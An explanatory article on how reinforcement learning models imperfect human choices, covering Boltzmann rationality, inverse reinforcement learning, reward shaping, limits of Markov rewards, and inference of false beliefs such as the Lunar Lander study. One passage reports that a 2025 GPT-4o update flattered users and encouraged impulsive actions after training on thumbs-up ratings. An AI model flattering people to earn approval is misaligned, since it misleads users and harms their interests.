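# Modelling subrational human behaviour in reinforcement learning: what a reward function cannot represent

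## How reinforcement learning describes a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. Researchers and companies also use its mathematics to model people. Engineers use it to predict what a driver will do next, economists to estimate what consumers want, and AI companies to turn human ratings into a training signal for language models. In the usual model, a person has fixed preferences, knows what each action leads to, discounts future rewards at a constant rate, and chooses the best available course of action, apart from some random errors.

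People often don't follow the best policy for their own goals. They stay up late before an important day, misjudge the grip of an icy road and abandon their diets. Behaviour that departs systematically from the best policy is called subrational, which is not a judgement of the person. Modelling it in reinforcement learning requires deciding which part of the model to change, and the reward is only one option.

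### The decision process

Reinforcement learning commonly models decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP by its states, actions, starting-state probabilities, transition function, reward function R and discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step and represents what the agent wants. A policy represents the agent's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each state.

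A policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 at one step's distance and for 8.1 at two. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s onward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

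Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s

The equation reduces a long plan to a comparison of single steps, because V(s′) already accounts for all later rewards. If the problem has a final step, one can compute the values backwards from it.

Suppose a person decides at night between going to bed and watching another episode of a series. Bed brings an immediate reward of 0 and the episode brings 3. The chance of waking rested is 0.9 after an early night and 0.2 after the episode; otherwise the person wakes tired. In the morning there is a hard task and an easy one. A rested person gets 10 from the hard task and 4 from the easy one, a tired person 1 and 4. Nothing follows, so the morning values are simply the best rewards on offer: 10 if rested, 4 if tired. With γ = 0.9,

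Q(night, bed) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4) = 8.46

Q(night, episode) = 3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4) = 7.68

Bed is the better action by 0.78, although the episode is more pleasant at the time.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed optimal behaviour and found that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. The method has nonetheless worked on real people at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that estimated drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

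When the inferred reward is only a tool for imitation, it need not match anyone's actual motives. Skalse and Abate distinguish this use from trying to find out what a person really wants, which fails if the reward is false.

Either use requires a behavioural model, meaning an assumed rule by which a person's reward produces their policy. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the point in general form: any method that learns rewards from people contains a model of the people. Perfect optimality is the simplest such rule and a brittle one, since a single slip rules out every reward function under which it was a slip. Much of the field therefore assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

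P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b)), summed over all available actions b

Mathematicians call this formula the softmax. The number α, which papers call the temperature or rationality parameter, sets how closely choice follows value. (Many papers write it as β, which economists also use for discounting.) At α = 0, the person in the example goes to bed half the time. At α = 1, they go to bed on 69 nights in 100, and at α = 5, on 98. Much of the rule's appeal is that it makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the rule to work by Luce in 1959 and cautions that it describes an inability to optimise, and does not by itself describe someone who is still learning.

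Economists reached the same formula from a different starting point, in models called dynamic discrete choice. In Rust's 1987 version, which extends McFadden's work on one-off choices, the person makes no mistakes. Each action carries an additional reward that the person sees but the researcher does not. If these hidden rewards follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with scale σ, the choices look random to the researcher and follow the softmax with α = 1/σ. A third derivation, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Skalse and Abate give this some psychological justification with the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections because the faster plan is fragile.

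The formulas differ only in the values they use. Plain Boltzmann rationality uses the Q-values of a perfect planner, whereas the economic and entropy versions use "soft" values, which take into account that later choices will also vary. In the bedtime example, with σ = 1, switching to soft values changes each Q-value by at most 0.04. The interpretations differ more, since the same variation in choices can represent error, reasons that the observer cannot see, or a preference for varied behaviour.

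Boltzmann rationality is also the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique companies use to fit language models to human preferences. Annotators compare two responses, and the probability that they prefer one of them depends on α times the difference in reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically fix α as a single constant, which treats all human error as uniform noise. Their counterexample is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. If the correct answer has the higher reward, no α of zero or more can produce a majority for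 the wrong one.

### Where an error can sit

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases by altering the terms of the Bellman equation one at a time. Their procedure helps identify where an error could enter.

A bias can enter through the **reward**. Many people turn down a bet with even odds of winning 12 dollars or losing 10, because losing 10 matters more to them than winning 12. Chan and colleagues represent this by transforming each reward, so that a gain of r becomes log(1 + r) and a loss of r becomes −c log(1 + r). With c = 2, the bet has an average value of about −1.1, so the person declines. Someone with this bias acts exactly like a standard agent with a different reward function, so a reward function can fully represent the bias.

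A person's **believed dynamics** may also differ slightly from the real ones. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) give the examples of a player who hits a tennis ball into the net and a driver who skids on ice. Both may want the right thing and choose actions that would work if the world behaved as they expect. Chan and colleagues model one such mistake, the illusion of control, by raising every transition probability to a power n and rescaling. As n grows, the modelled person comes closer to treating the most likely outcome as certain.

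With **discounting**, the person foresees the consequence but gives it too little weight, like someone who skips a dental check-up to save an afternoon and later needs a root canal. A low γ represents constant impatience of this sort. Human impatience often seems steeper over short delays than over long ones, a pattern no single γ can represent.

**Planning** fails when a person doesn't consider a consequence at all. For example, a driver moves into the faster lane without thinking ahead to the junction where that lane ends. Chan and colleagues simulate this with a person who looks only h steps ahead, and they classify it as discounting. The two overlap because someone who cannot see past h steps will make the same choices as someone who does not care about anything past h steps.

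The rest is **random noise**, such as pressing the wrong button in a lift. It has no direction, and α controls how much there is.

Other parts of the model can be changed too. Chan and colleagues, for example, replace the sum of rewards with a maximum to imitate people who judge an experience by its most intense moment. But the parts described above are enough to show the problem, because changing any one of them can keep the person in the bedtime example awake.

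| Change to the model | Q of bed | Q of episode | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.46 | 7.68 | Bed |
| Reward: the episode is worth 4, not 3 | 8.46 | 8.68 | Episode |
| Beliefs: the person puts the chance of waking rested after the episode at 0.5, not 0.2 | 8.46 | 9.30 | Episode |
| Discounting: γ is 0.5, not 0.9 | 4.70 | 5.60 | Episode |
| Planning: the person looks one step ahead | 0 | 3 | Episode |
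| Noise: α = 1 | 8.46 | 7.68 | Episode on 31 nights in 100 |

More nights of observation would rule out noise as the only explanation, since the softmax never makes the worse action the more frequent one, but they would not distinguish between the other explanations. With α = 1, the person with the mistaken belief about sleep watches the episode on about 70 nights in 100. An IRL method that assumes correct beliefs, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and that takes the other rewards as given, can only adjust the reward for the episode, so it infers 4.62 instead of the true value of 3. The inferred reward predicts exactly how often the person watches but overstates how much they value the episode. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict the smoking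 well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

### What a misreading costs

If an assistant plans the person's evenings using the inferred reward and the true facts about sleep, it starts the episode every night, because the episode scores 9.30 and bed scores 8.46. This is the worse choice by the person's own rewards, and the person made that mistake on only 70 nights in 100. Skalse and Abate proved that even mild errors in the assumed discount rate or dynamics can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

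Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as evidence of enjoyment refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Their formal model gives each user of an online platform an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, the impulsive self may carry the user straight on to the next; if it does not, the forward-looking self decides whether to leave. The platform aims only to maximise the user's welfare, as the forward-looking self judges it, but observes only how long people stay. Longer sessions would mean higher welfare if users had no impulsive self, but with one they can mean either more welfare or less, so a platform that maximises session length may harm users even without a profit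 motive.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The exact share depends on their model of habit and temptation, but it is based partly on the simpler finding that people who could set limits on their future screen time cut their use substantially.

A less clear-cut case comes from AI training, which itself uses reinforcement learning. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause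 the problem, so the ratings were probably not the whole cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### The claim about proxy rewards

If the reward is the wrong place to represent some errors, designing it more carefully will not help with them. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) takes roughly this position. It compares its own method, which trains an agent to copy choices generated by a language model, with earlier work in which a language model supplies a proxy reward from a description in words. It argues that such a reward cannot generate human behaviour beyond what the reward reflects. It adds that subrational behaviour can come from incorrect beliefs about dynamics, and that a proxy reward does not handle non-exponential discounting.

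Taken literally, the general statement is close to a truism, and its significance depends on how much behaviour some reward could reflect. The point about discounting is more specific. A constant γ fixes the relative weight of any two dates, so it cannot describe a person who reverses their ranking of two rewards merely because both have come nearer. Whether a suitably chosen reward could make up for this may depend on what information the reward function can use.

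On beliefs, Coletta and colleagues rely on Reddy and colleagues, whose argument is about where suboptimal behaviour comes from, which is weaker than showing that no reward could reproduce it. In the bedtime example, a false reward of 4.62 exactly reproduced the choices of a person with a false belief, as long as the options and the facts about sleep stayed the same.

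## What a fitted reward can reproduce, and where it fails

A policy is stationary if it gives the same probabilities every time the same state comes up. For any stationary policy in a fixed environment, one can write down a reward that makes a standard agent follow it. The false reward of 4.62 in the bedtime example is one case of this. Taken literally, then, the claim that no reward can make a standard agent behave subrationally is false. Coletta and colleagues have a narrower point, about what happens when the environment changes.

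### Building a reward from behaviour

Suppose a person takes every available action at least occasionally, and let α = 1 throughout. Find a table of numbers Q(s, a) whose softmax gives the observed probabilities. The logarithms of the probabilities are one such table, and adding the same amount to every action in a state gives others. Let V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), the soft value of the state. Then set

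r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

When a standard agent plans with this reward, the Bellman equation adds back what the formula subtracted. The agent's Q-values therefore equal the numbers in the table, and its choices match the person's. The calculation doesn't use the reason for the behaviour, so the fit is equally good whether the person has false beliefs, cares too little about the future or decides by rolling dice.

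Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that one can choose the value of every state freely, and that each choice of values v gives exactly one reward that fits:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With ten states and three actions, a reward function has 30 unknown values, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves ten values free to choose, one for each state. Researchers who want a single reward function have to select it by some convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses least squares to select one.

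The construction also works for plain Boltzmann rationality, where V(s) is the largest Q-value in the state. If the person always takes the same action in a given state, a simpler reward works, giving 1 for that action and 0 for any other. However, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a deterministic policy shows which action is best but not by how much.

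Setting v to zero everywhere leaves r = log π. Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator", and it fits the observed policy perfectly. For the person who watches the episode on 70 nights in 100, it assigns a reward of about −0.36 to the episode and −1.20 to bed. Every state then has a soft value of log 1 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by looking ahead. The reward is just the observed policy on a log scale. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods come close to this because they tacitly assume that the person they observe is myopic.

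### Two doors

A person stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room A, which is worth ln 4 (about 1.39) to them, and the right door leads to room B, which is worth nothing. The walk is short enough to ignore discounting. Under the softmax, the person goes left with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent.

An observer fits r = log π to these choices. The fitted reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the left door, ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the right door and zero in either room. Someone then swaps the rooms and tells both the person and the fitted agent. The person now goes right 80 per cent of the time, because room A is on the right. The fitted agent still goes left 80 per cent of the time, because its reward depends only on the doors.

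Other rewards fit the original choices just as well but fail in different ways. Suppose room A gives a reward of 100 and the left door carries a penalty of 98.61. The difference is still ln 4, so this agent also goes left 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose the left door leads to room B one time in ten. The person hardly reacts, but the agent almost never goes left, because its expected reward from the room falls to 90 while the penalty stays at 98.61.

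| Reward | Goes left, rooms as observed | Goes left, left door leads to A nine times in ten | Goes left, rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A pays ln 4 (the person's own) | 80% | 78% | 20% |
| log π on the doors | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Room A pays 100, left door costs 98.61 | 80% | 0.02% | about 0% |

### Why rewards that agree can part company

The operation behind these examples is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Engineers use it to speed up learning by adding hints along the way. It takes any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and changes the reward to

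r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the added rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same constant, and Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action, so the ranking of actions does not change.

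The log π reward is the person's true reward after shaping, with their own value function as the potential. The potential is ln 4 for room A, 0 for room B and ln 5 for the hall. The shaped reward is 0 + ln 4 − ln 5 = ln 0.8 for the left door and ln 4 − ln 4 = 0 for room A, because shaping moves the room's value into the reward for the door that leads to it.

Shaping is harmless in every environment as long as the reward depends on the next state s′. If the rooms are swapped, the bonus for entering room A moves with room A. Shaping causes errors when the reward depends only on s and a, as the fitted reward does. Φ(s′) is then replaced by its average under the transition probabilities, and the old probabilities stay in the reward after the environment changes. Letting the reward depend on s′ is not enough to fix this, because one cannot tell from choices in one environment whether a payoff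 belongs to the door or to the room behind it.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently the rewards rank policies. They proved that any change in the dynamics, even a slight one in a single state, puts some of the rewards that fitted the observed behaviour under the old dynamics at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. A change in the discount rate does the same, provided actions affect what happens next. The reward that gives 100 for a room and −98.61 for its door illustrates why this can happen, because huge values that cancel in one environment need not cancel in another. This is a worst-case result, and an analyst with good reason to rule out such rewards can do better.

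Letting the reward depend only on the state is one way to rule out rewards that fit the behaviour but fail when the dynamics change. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics connect the states closely enough, a state-only reward that fits the behaviour equals the true one plus a constant. It therefore works under any dynamics. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar condition in terms of the rank of the transition matrix.

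Fu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's moves from an imitator's, and derives the reward from that classifier. One expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. In the original body, a rival method that only copies the expert's policy scored 1,359, compared with the expert's 1,538. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of the legs. The copied policy scored −59 and did not move forward. An ant trained from scratch on the state-only reward scored 130 by crawling on its hind legs, and one trained on the true reward scored 316. In a maze whose wall had moved, agents trained on rewards that depended on both states and actions took the old route, which was now blocked, while an agent trained on the state-only reward reached the goal.

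The experts in these experiments were close to optimal, so human error did not cause the failures. The remedy assumes that reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust observe that economic applications rarely satisfy this assumption, because people care about what they do as well as where they end up. A shopper, for instance, cares about the price of a purchase.

A fitted reward can also mispredict when the person acts on a false belief. Suppose the series in the bedtime example moves to an earlier slot, so that the chance of waking rested after an episode really is 0.5, as the person with the false belief already thought. That person still watches on 70 nights in 100, but the fitted reward of 4.62, combined with the new facts, predicts 92. The reward log π, which failed in the doors example, gives the right answer because the behaviour stayed the same. Which fitted reward still predicts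 correctly after a change therefore depends on why the person behaved that way, and the fit contains no information about that.

### What depends on carrying over

Imitating behaviour in the setting where it was recorded hardly requires a reward, since the recorded policy is enough. Most other uses involve a change from that setting.

Economists call this problem with prediction the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so patterns in old data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite it as the reason to look for the specific rewards people face, not just any reward that fits. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied too little to show what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated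 car owners' preferences and computed how the market would respond to other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could make most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut emissions. The log π reward, fitted under the old tax, would predict that everyone goes on buying exactly as before.

The same difficulty arises within simulations. A simulated household faces prices that depend on what the other households do, so its environment shifts as the simulation runs, even if the modeller changes nothing.

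The choice of reward affects judgements of welfare even when behaviour stays the same. Under log π, rooms A and B both have a value of zero, so the person is equally well off in either. The observed policy is also optimal by construction. A reward with this property cannot be used to detect that someone is making a mistake, which an assistant would need to know before offering help.

### What no Markov reward can express

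The behaviour considered so far is a single stationary policy. A Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on the history, cannot represent some other targets, even in one fixed environment. This runs against the reward hypothesis, a common assumption in the field that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a reward can express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of paths. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is, on a grid where the state records only the position. The smallest nontrivial case has two states and two actions, and requires the agent to take a different action in each state.

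For example, half of a group might eat a big lunch and a small dinner, while the other half does the reverse. A reward that makes both habits optimal must make big and small meals equally good at lunch, and equally good at dinner. Eating two big meals or two small ones is then optimal too. If an analyst fits a reward to the pooled data, the resulting agent chooses a big meal half the time at lunch and half the time at dinner. On half of all days it eats two big meals or two small ones, which nobody in the group does.

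Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became more varied. The paper also gives an efficient linear-programming procedure that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

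Attitudes to risk come closer to the errors people make. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton wrote that a single reward can represent "different trade-offs over time, and risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. Whether a reward can represent an attitude to risk depends on what the person is cautious about. In Chan and colleagues' model, a loss-averse person transforms each gain and loss separately, which a reward can capture. Someone who cares about the logarithm of their total savings will accept an even bet to win 12 or lose 10 if they have more than 60, and refuse the same bet if they have less. If the state records only that a bet is on offer, no stationary policy describes this person.

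Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general version. If γ is at least 0.5 and a second reward ranks all conceivable paths as the first does, its return can differ from the first only by a constant and a change of scale. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the logarithm of another's. They also found that a Markov reward can combine several goals only by giving each a fixed weight. It cannot represent someone who always attends to whichever of health and career is doing worse, because the right choice depends on how each has gone so far.

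Such results depend on what counts as expressing a goal. Skalse and Abate note that the question is trivial if the goal is a single deterministic stationary policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies the conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis holds, rather than confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out one consequence, that a numerical reward cannot represent a person's inability to compare two options.

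### Enlarging the state

A reward function can reproduce these behaviours if the state includes more information. If the state includes savings, a reward equal to the change in the logarithm of savings reproduces the cautious gambler, provided future rewards are not discounted. If it includes the size of the person's lunch, a reward can favour a small dinner after a large lunch and a large dinner after a small one. If it includes the date, the formula of Cao and colleagues can be applied separately at each date, which is enough even for someone who plans all week to go to the gym on Friday and then cancels. If the state contains the entire history, every pattern of behaviour is a stationary policy, and a fitted reward can reproduce it.

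In a single environment, this reply is correct and often requires little extra information. One number is enough to record savings, and one bit is enough for lunch. The gambler also plausibly cares about savings, so a reward that depends on them may describe what the gambler wants.

The number of possible histories grows quickly when nobody knows which part of the past matters. A day in the bedtime example can go eight ways, with two choices at night, two ways of waking and two tasks in the morning. A month of such days has 8³⁰ possible histories, about 10²⁷. Almost none of them will ever occur, and most of those that do will occur only once, which is too few times to estimate how often the person would choose each action. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards on whole histories.

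A larger state does not solve the problem of the two doors either. Skalse and Abate concede that in an environment shaped like a tree, where paths never rejoin after they split, some reward can imitate any attitude to risk. But constructing that reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and it stops producing the same behaviour elsewhere. They prove a similar result for instructions that something must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any given environment, an ordinary reward can penalise the states from which there is no way back. But somebody has to list those states first, and the list becomes wrong when a change to the environment, such as a locked door, cuts off the way back from other states.

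## Errors that come from wrong beliefs about what actions do

Some behaviour works badly in the real world but would work well if the person's beliefs about the world were true. Reddy and colleagues build their model of human error on this idea, citing a classic experiment in which people's judgements about projectiles came closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone who makes this mistake when steering a boat will keep overshooting the jetty. An observer who assumes that the person knows the real physics has to attribute the error to carelessness or an odd preference. Reddy and colleagues instead give the modelled person the wrong physics and assume that they plan nearly optimally with it. They use the term "internal dynamics" for the transition probabilities that the person believes are true.

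The internal dynamics a person plans with may differ from the dynamics they would describe if asked. Reddy and colleagues allow that someone may know the real physics but lack the capacity to plan with it, and so use a simplified version.

### Writing a false belief as a reward

On a single task, a standard agent with correct beliefs can copy a mistaken person if its reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [T_believed(s′ | s, a) − T_real(s′ | s, a)] V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

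Here r is the person's true reward and V(s′) is what the person thinks state s′ is worth. When the agent plans with r′ and the real dynamics, the T_real terms cancel, leaving the Q-values the person computed from their own beliefs. In the bedtime example, the person believes the chance of waking rested after an episode is 0.5, but it is really 0.2, and waking rested is worth 6 more than waking tired. The correction is 0.9 × 0.3 × 6 = 1.62, which raises the reward for the episode from 3 to the 4.62 seen earlier.

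The correction contains V, which depends on the person's goal. Suppose someone driving a remote-controlled car thinks the steering is reversed. The car is in the middle of a track and gets one move. Pushing the lever left sends it to the left end, but the person expects it to go right. Reaching the end with the target is worth 2, and reaching the other end is worth nothing. With α = 1 and no discounting, the person pushes the lever the wrong way 88% of the time.

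| Target | Person pushes right | Fitted reward for pushing right | Fitted reward for pushing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 88% | +2 | −2 |
| Right end | 12% | −2 | +2 |

An analyst who sees only the first row would conclude that the person likes pushing the lever to the right. If the target moves to the right end and the analyst keeps that reward, the fitted agent pushes right more than 99% of the time, while the person usually pushes left. The person's apparent preference reverses every time the target changes, but their belief about the lever stays the same and predicts their behaviour in both rows.

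Noise does not explain the behaviour either, because the person usually chooses the worse action. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which approximates biased behaviour as noisy behaviour, warns that a robot may infer the wrong intent as a result. The right kind of help also depends on the explanation. An assistant that infers that the person likes the right-hand lever position would leave them alone, whereas one that has identified the false belief could swap the controls.

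### Estimating what a person believes

Standard methods for learning dynamics fit a model to records of what happened after each action. They cannot recover a false belief, because the outcome the person expected may never have occurred. Reddy and colleagues' method, inverse soft Q-learning, uses only the states and the person's actions. The researcher knows the rewards and estimates the dynamics the person believes in, which is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning.

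The researcher first records the person on several tasks with known rewards R₁, R₂, …. Each task has its own Q-function, since the same action can be good for one goal and bad for another, but all tasks share the same internal dynamics T. The method models the probability of each action as a softmax of the Q-values and searches for Q-values that make the recorded actions likely.

This alone would reveal nothing about beliefs, because an unrestricted table of Q-values can fit almost any set of actions. The soft Bellman equation supplies the connection. For task i, let

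δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

The method requires the Q-value that explains the actions to equal the Q-value that follows from the known reward and the beliefs it attributes to the person, for every task, state and action. It therefore accepts only Q-values that a single set of beliefs could have produced.

In practice, Reddy and colleagues turn the requirement into a penalty and minimise

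−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum covers the recorded actions, and the second covers every task, state and action. The number ρ sets how heavily the gaps count. If the states are continuous, as with position and speed, the method can't check every gap, so it checks a random sample and assumes that the person expects one definite next state from each action.

Behaviour on one task usually isn't enough to determine T, the person's beliefs about what actions do. When the target is on the left, the person who thinks the lever is reversed behaves exactly like someone who thinks that pushing right moves the car left and pushing left does nothing. When the target is on the right, the person who thinks the lever is reversed pushes left 88 times in 100, while the other pushes left 50 times in 100. Reddy and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which the estimated dynamics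 take the person straight to the target whatever they do, so no action counts as a mistake.

Inferring an agent's beliefs about what actions do requires observing its behaviour on many tasks. With ten states and three actions, a full table of beliefs has 270 free entries, while behaviour on one task supplies only 20 numbers. Even if every task added new information, it would take at least 14 tasks to determine the table. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that perform close to optimally: the transition function can be worked out from an agent's goals and policy, but determining it fully requires the optimal policy for several goals. That result concerns how well an agent has learned the actual dynamics, and does not recover the agent's own model, which may be mistaken.

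Besides using several tasks, Reddy and colleagues restrict the beliefs that the method may consider. Their "action intent" prior assumes that the person expects each action to do what some available action really does:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a), summed over the available actions b

The function f gives the probability that a person who takes action a means to do b. Someone who presses "left" and expects to move down has in effect confused two buttons. On a grid of 49 squares with four actions, describing beliefs this way reduces the table from 9,604 entries to 784, but it cannot represent beliefs in outcomes that no real action can produce.

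*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses the same ambiguity by asking which actions an agent might take given the uncertainty about its world model, rather than trying to select one model. In the car example, an analyst who had seen only the left-hand target would predict that the person pushes left between 50% and 88% of the time when the target moves.

### Tests on simulated users

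Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. There were 49 possible tasks, one for reaching each square on a seven-by-seven grid. One user confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere. Another confused them differently in different places, so it might believe that "left" moved it down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. They collected 1,000 demonstrations for each training task.

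The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. The first user's beliefs were much easier to learn than the second's, and the action-intent prior helped with the first user but had mixed effects with the second.

In a second test, a simulated user moved a point around a square with the arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, and the point kept moving after the user let go. The user believed that the keys controlled speed directly and that there was no inertia, so it steered the point back and forth past the target or out of the square. The method correctly estimated both beliefs from this behaviour.

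On the grid, estimating the user's beliefs first also helped to recover the reward. A standard IRL method that assumed correct beliefs failed to learn what the user with mixed-up buttons wanted. The same method learned accurate rewards when it used the internal dynamics that the researchers had estimated from other tasks. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

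The estimate of a person's beliefs does not always have to be exact. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, if choices respond to the reward in a sufficiently regular way. Without that condition, even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward. They applied the bound to wrong beliefs about what actions do.

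### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested whether real people behave like this by having 12 participants play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could stand in nine places, which provided nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice period, each participant played 45 rounds unaided and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between participants.

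The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and estimated which settings would make the participants' unaided play closest to optimal. Game speed mattered far more than the other parameters, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. This matched the researchers' observation that participants flew as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed.

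The assistance software used these estimated beliefs and did not need to know where the player wanted to land. Each time the player pressed a control, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action whose actual result would be closest to that.

With assistance, participants landed successfully significantly more often (F(1, 11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The assisted craft flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, and participants went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them steady the craft by switching quickly between thrusters. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, not a significant change. The gap between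 the two unaided ratings suggests that participants thought the game registered their key presses but did not do what they meant, which fits the theory.

The study gives weaker evidence about what the participants believed. A player who knows how fast the craft falls but reacts too slowly could produce similar data, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. The experiment compared assistance only with no assistance, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from modelling beliefs. The researchers assisted each participant using a model trained on the earlier participants, then confirmed that the participant's own unaided play led to the same model, so the group shared any misjudgement of the physics.

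Reddy and colleagues found that the method usually fails to learn the correct beliefs if the rewards are unknown. It also requires knowing the real dynamics and assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed. That assumption suits someone who has practised with a machine but still finds it unintuitive. In the continuous tasks, the dynamics models had at most seven parameters, and they say that larger models would need better ways to rule out spurious solutions.

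### When the wants are unknown too

A neuroscientist watching an animal forage does not know how much effort the animal will accept or how often it expects food to appear. Inverse rational control estimates both together. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) assumes an agent that is "rational but possibly mistaken". The agent knows what kind of task it faces but may be wrong about the task's parameters, such as how often food appears. It also cannot see everything that matters, so it estimates what is hidden and updates that estimate from what it observes.
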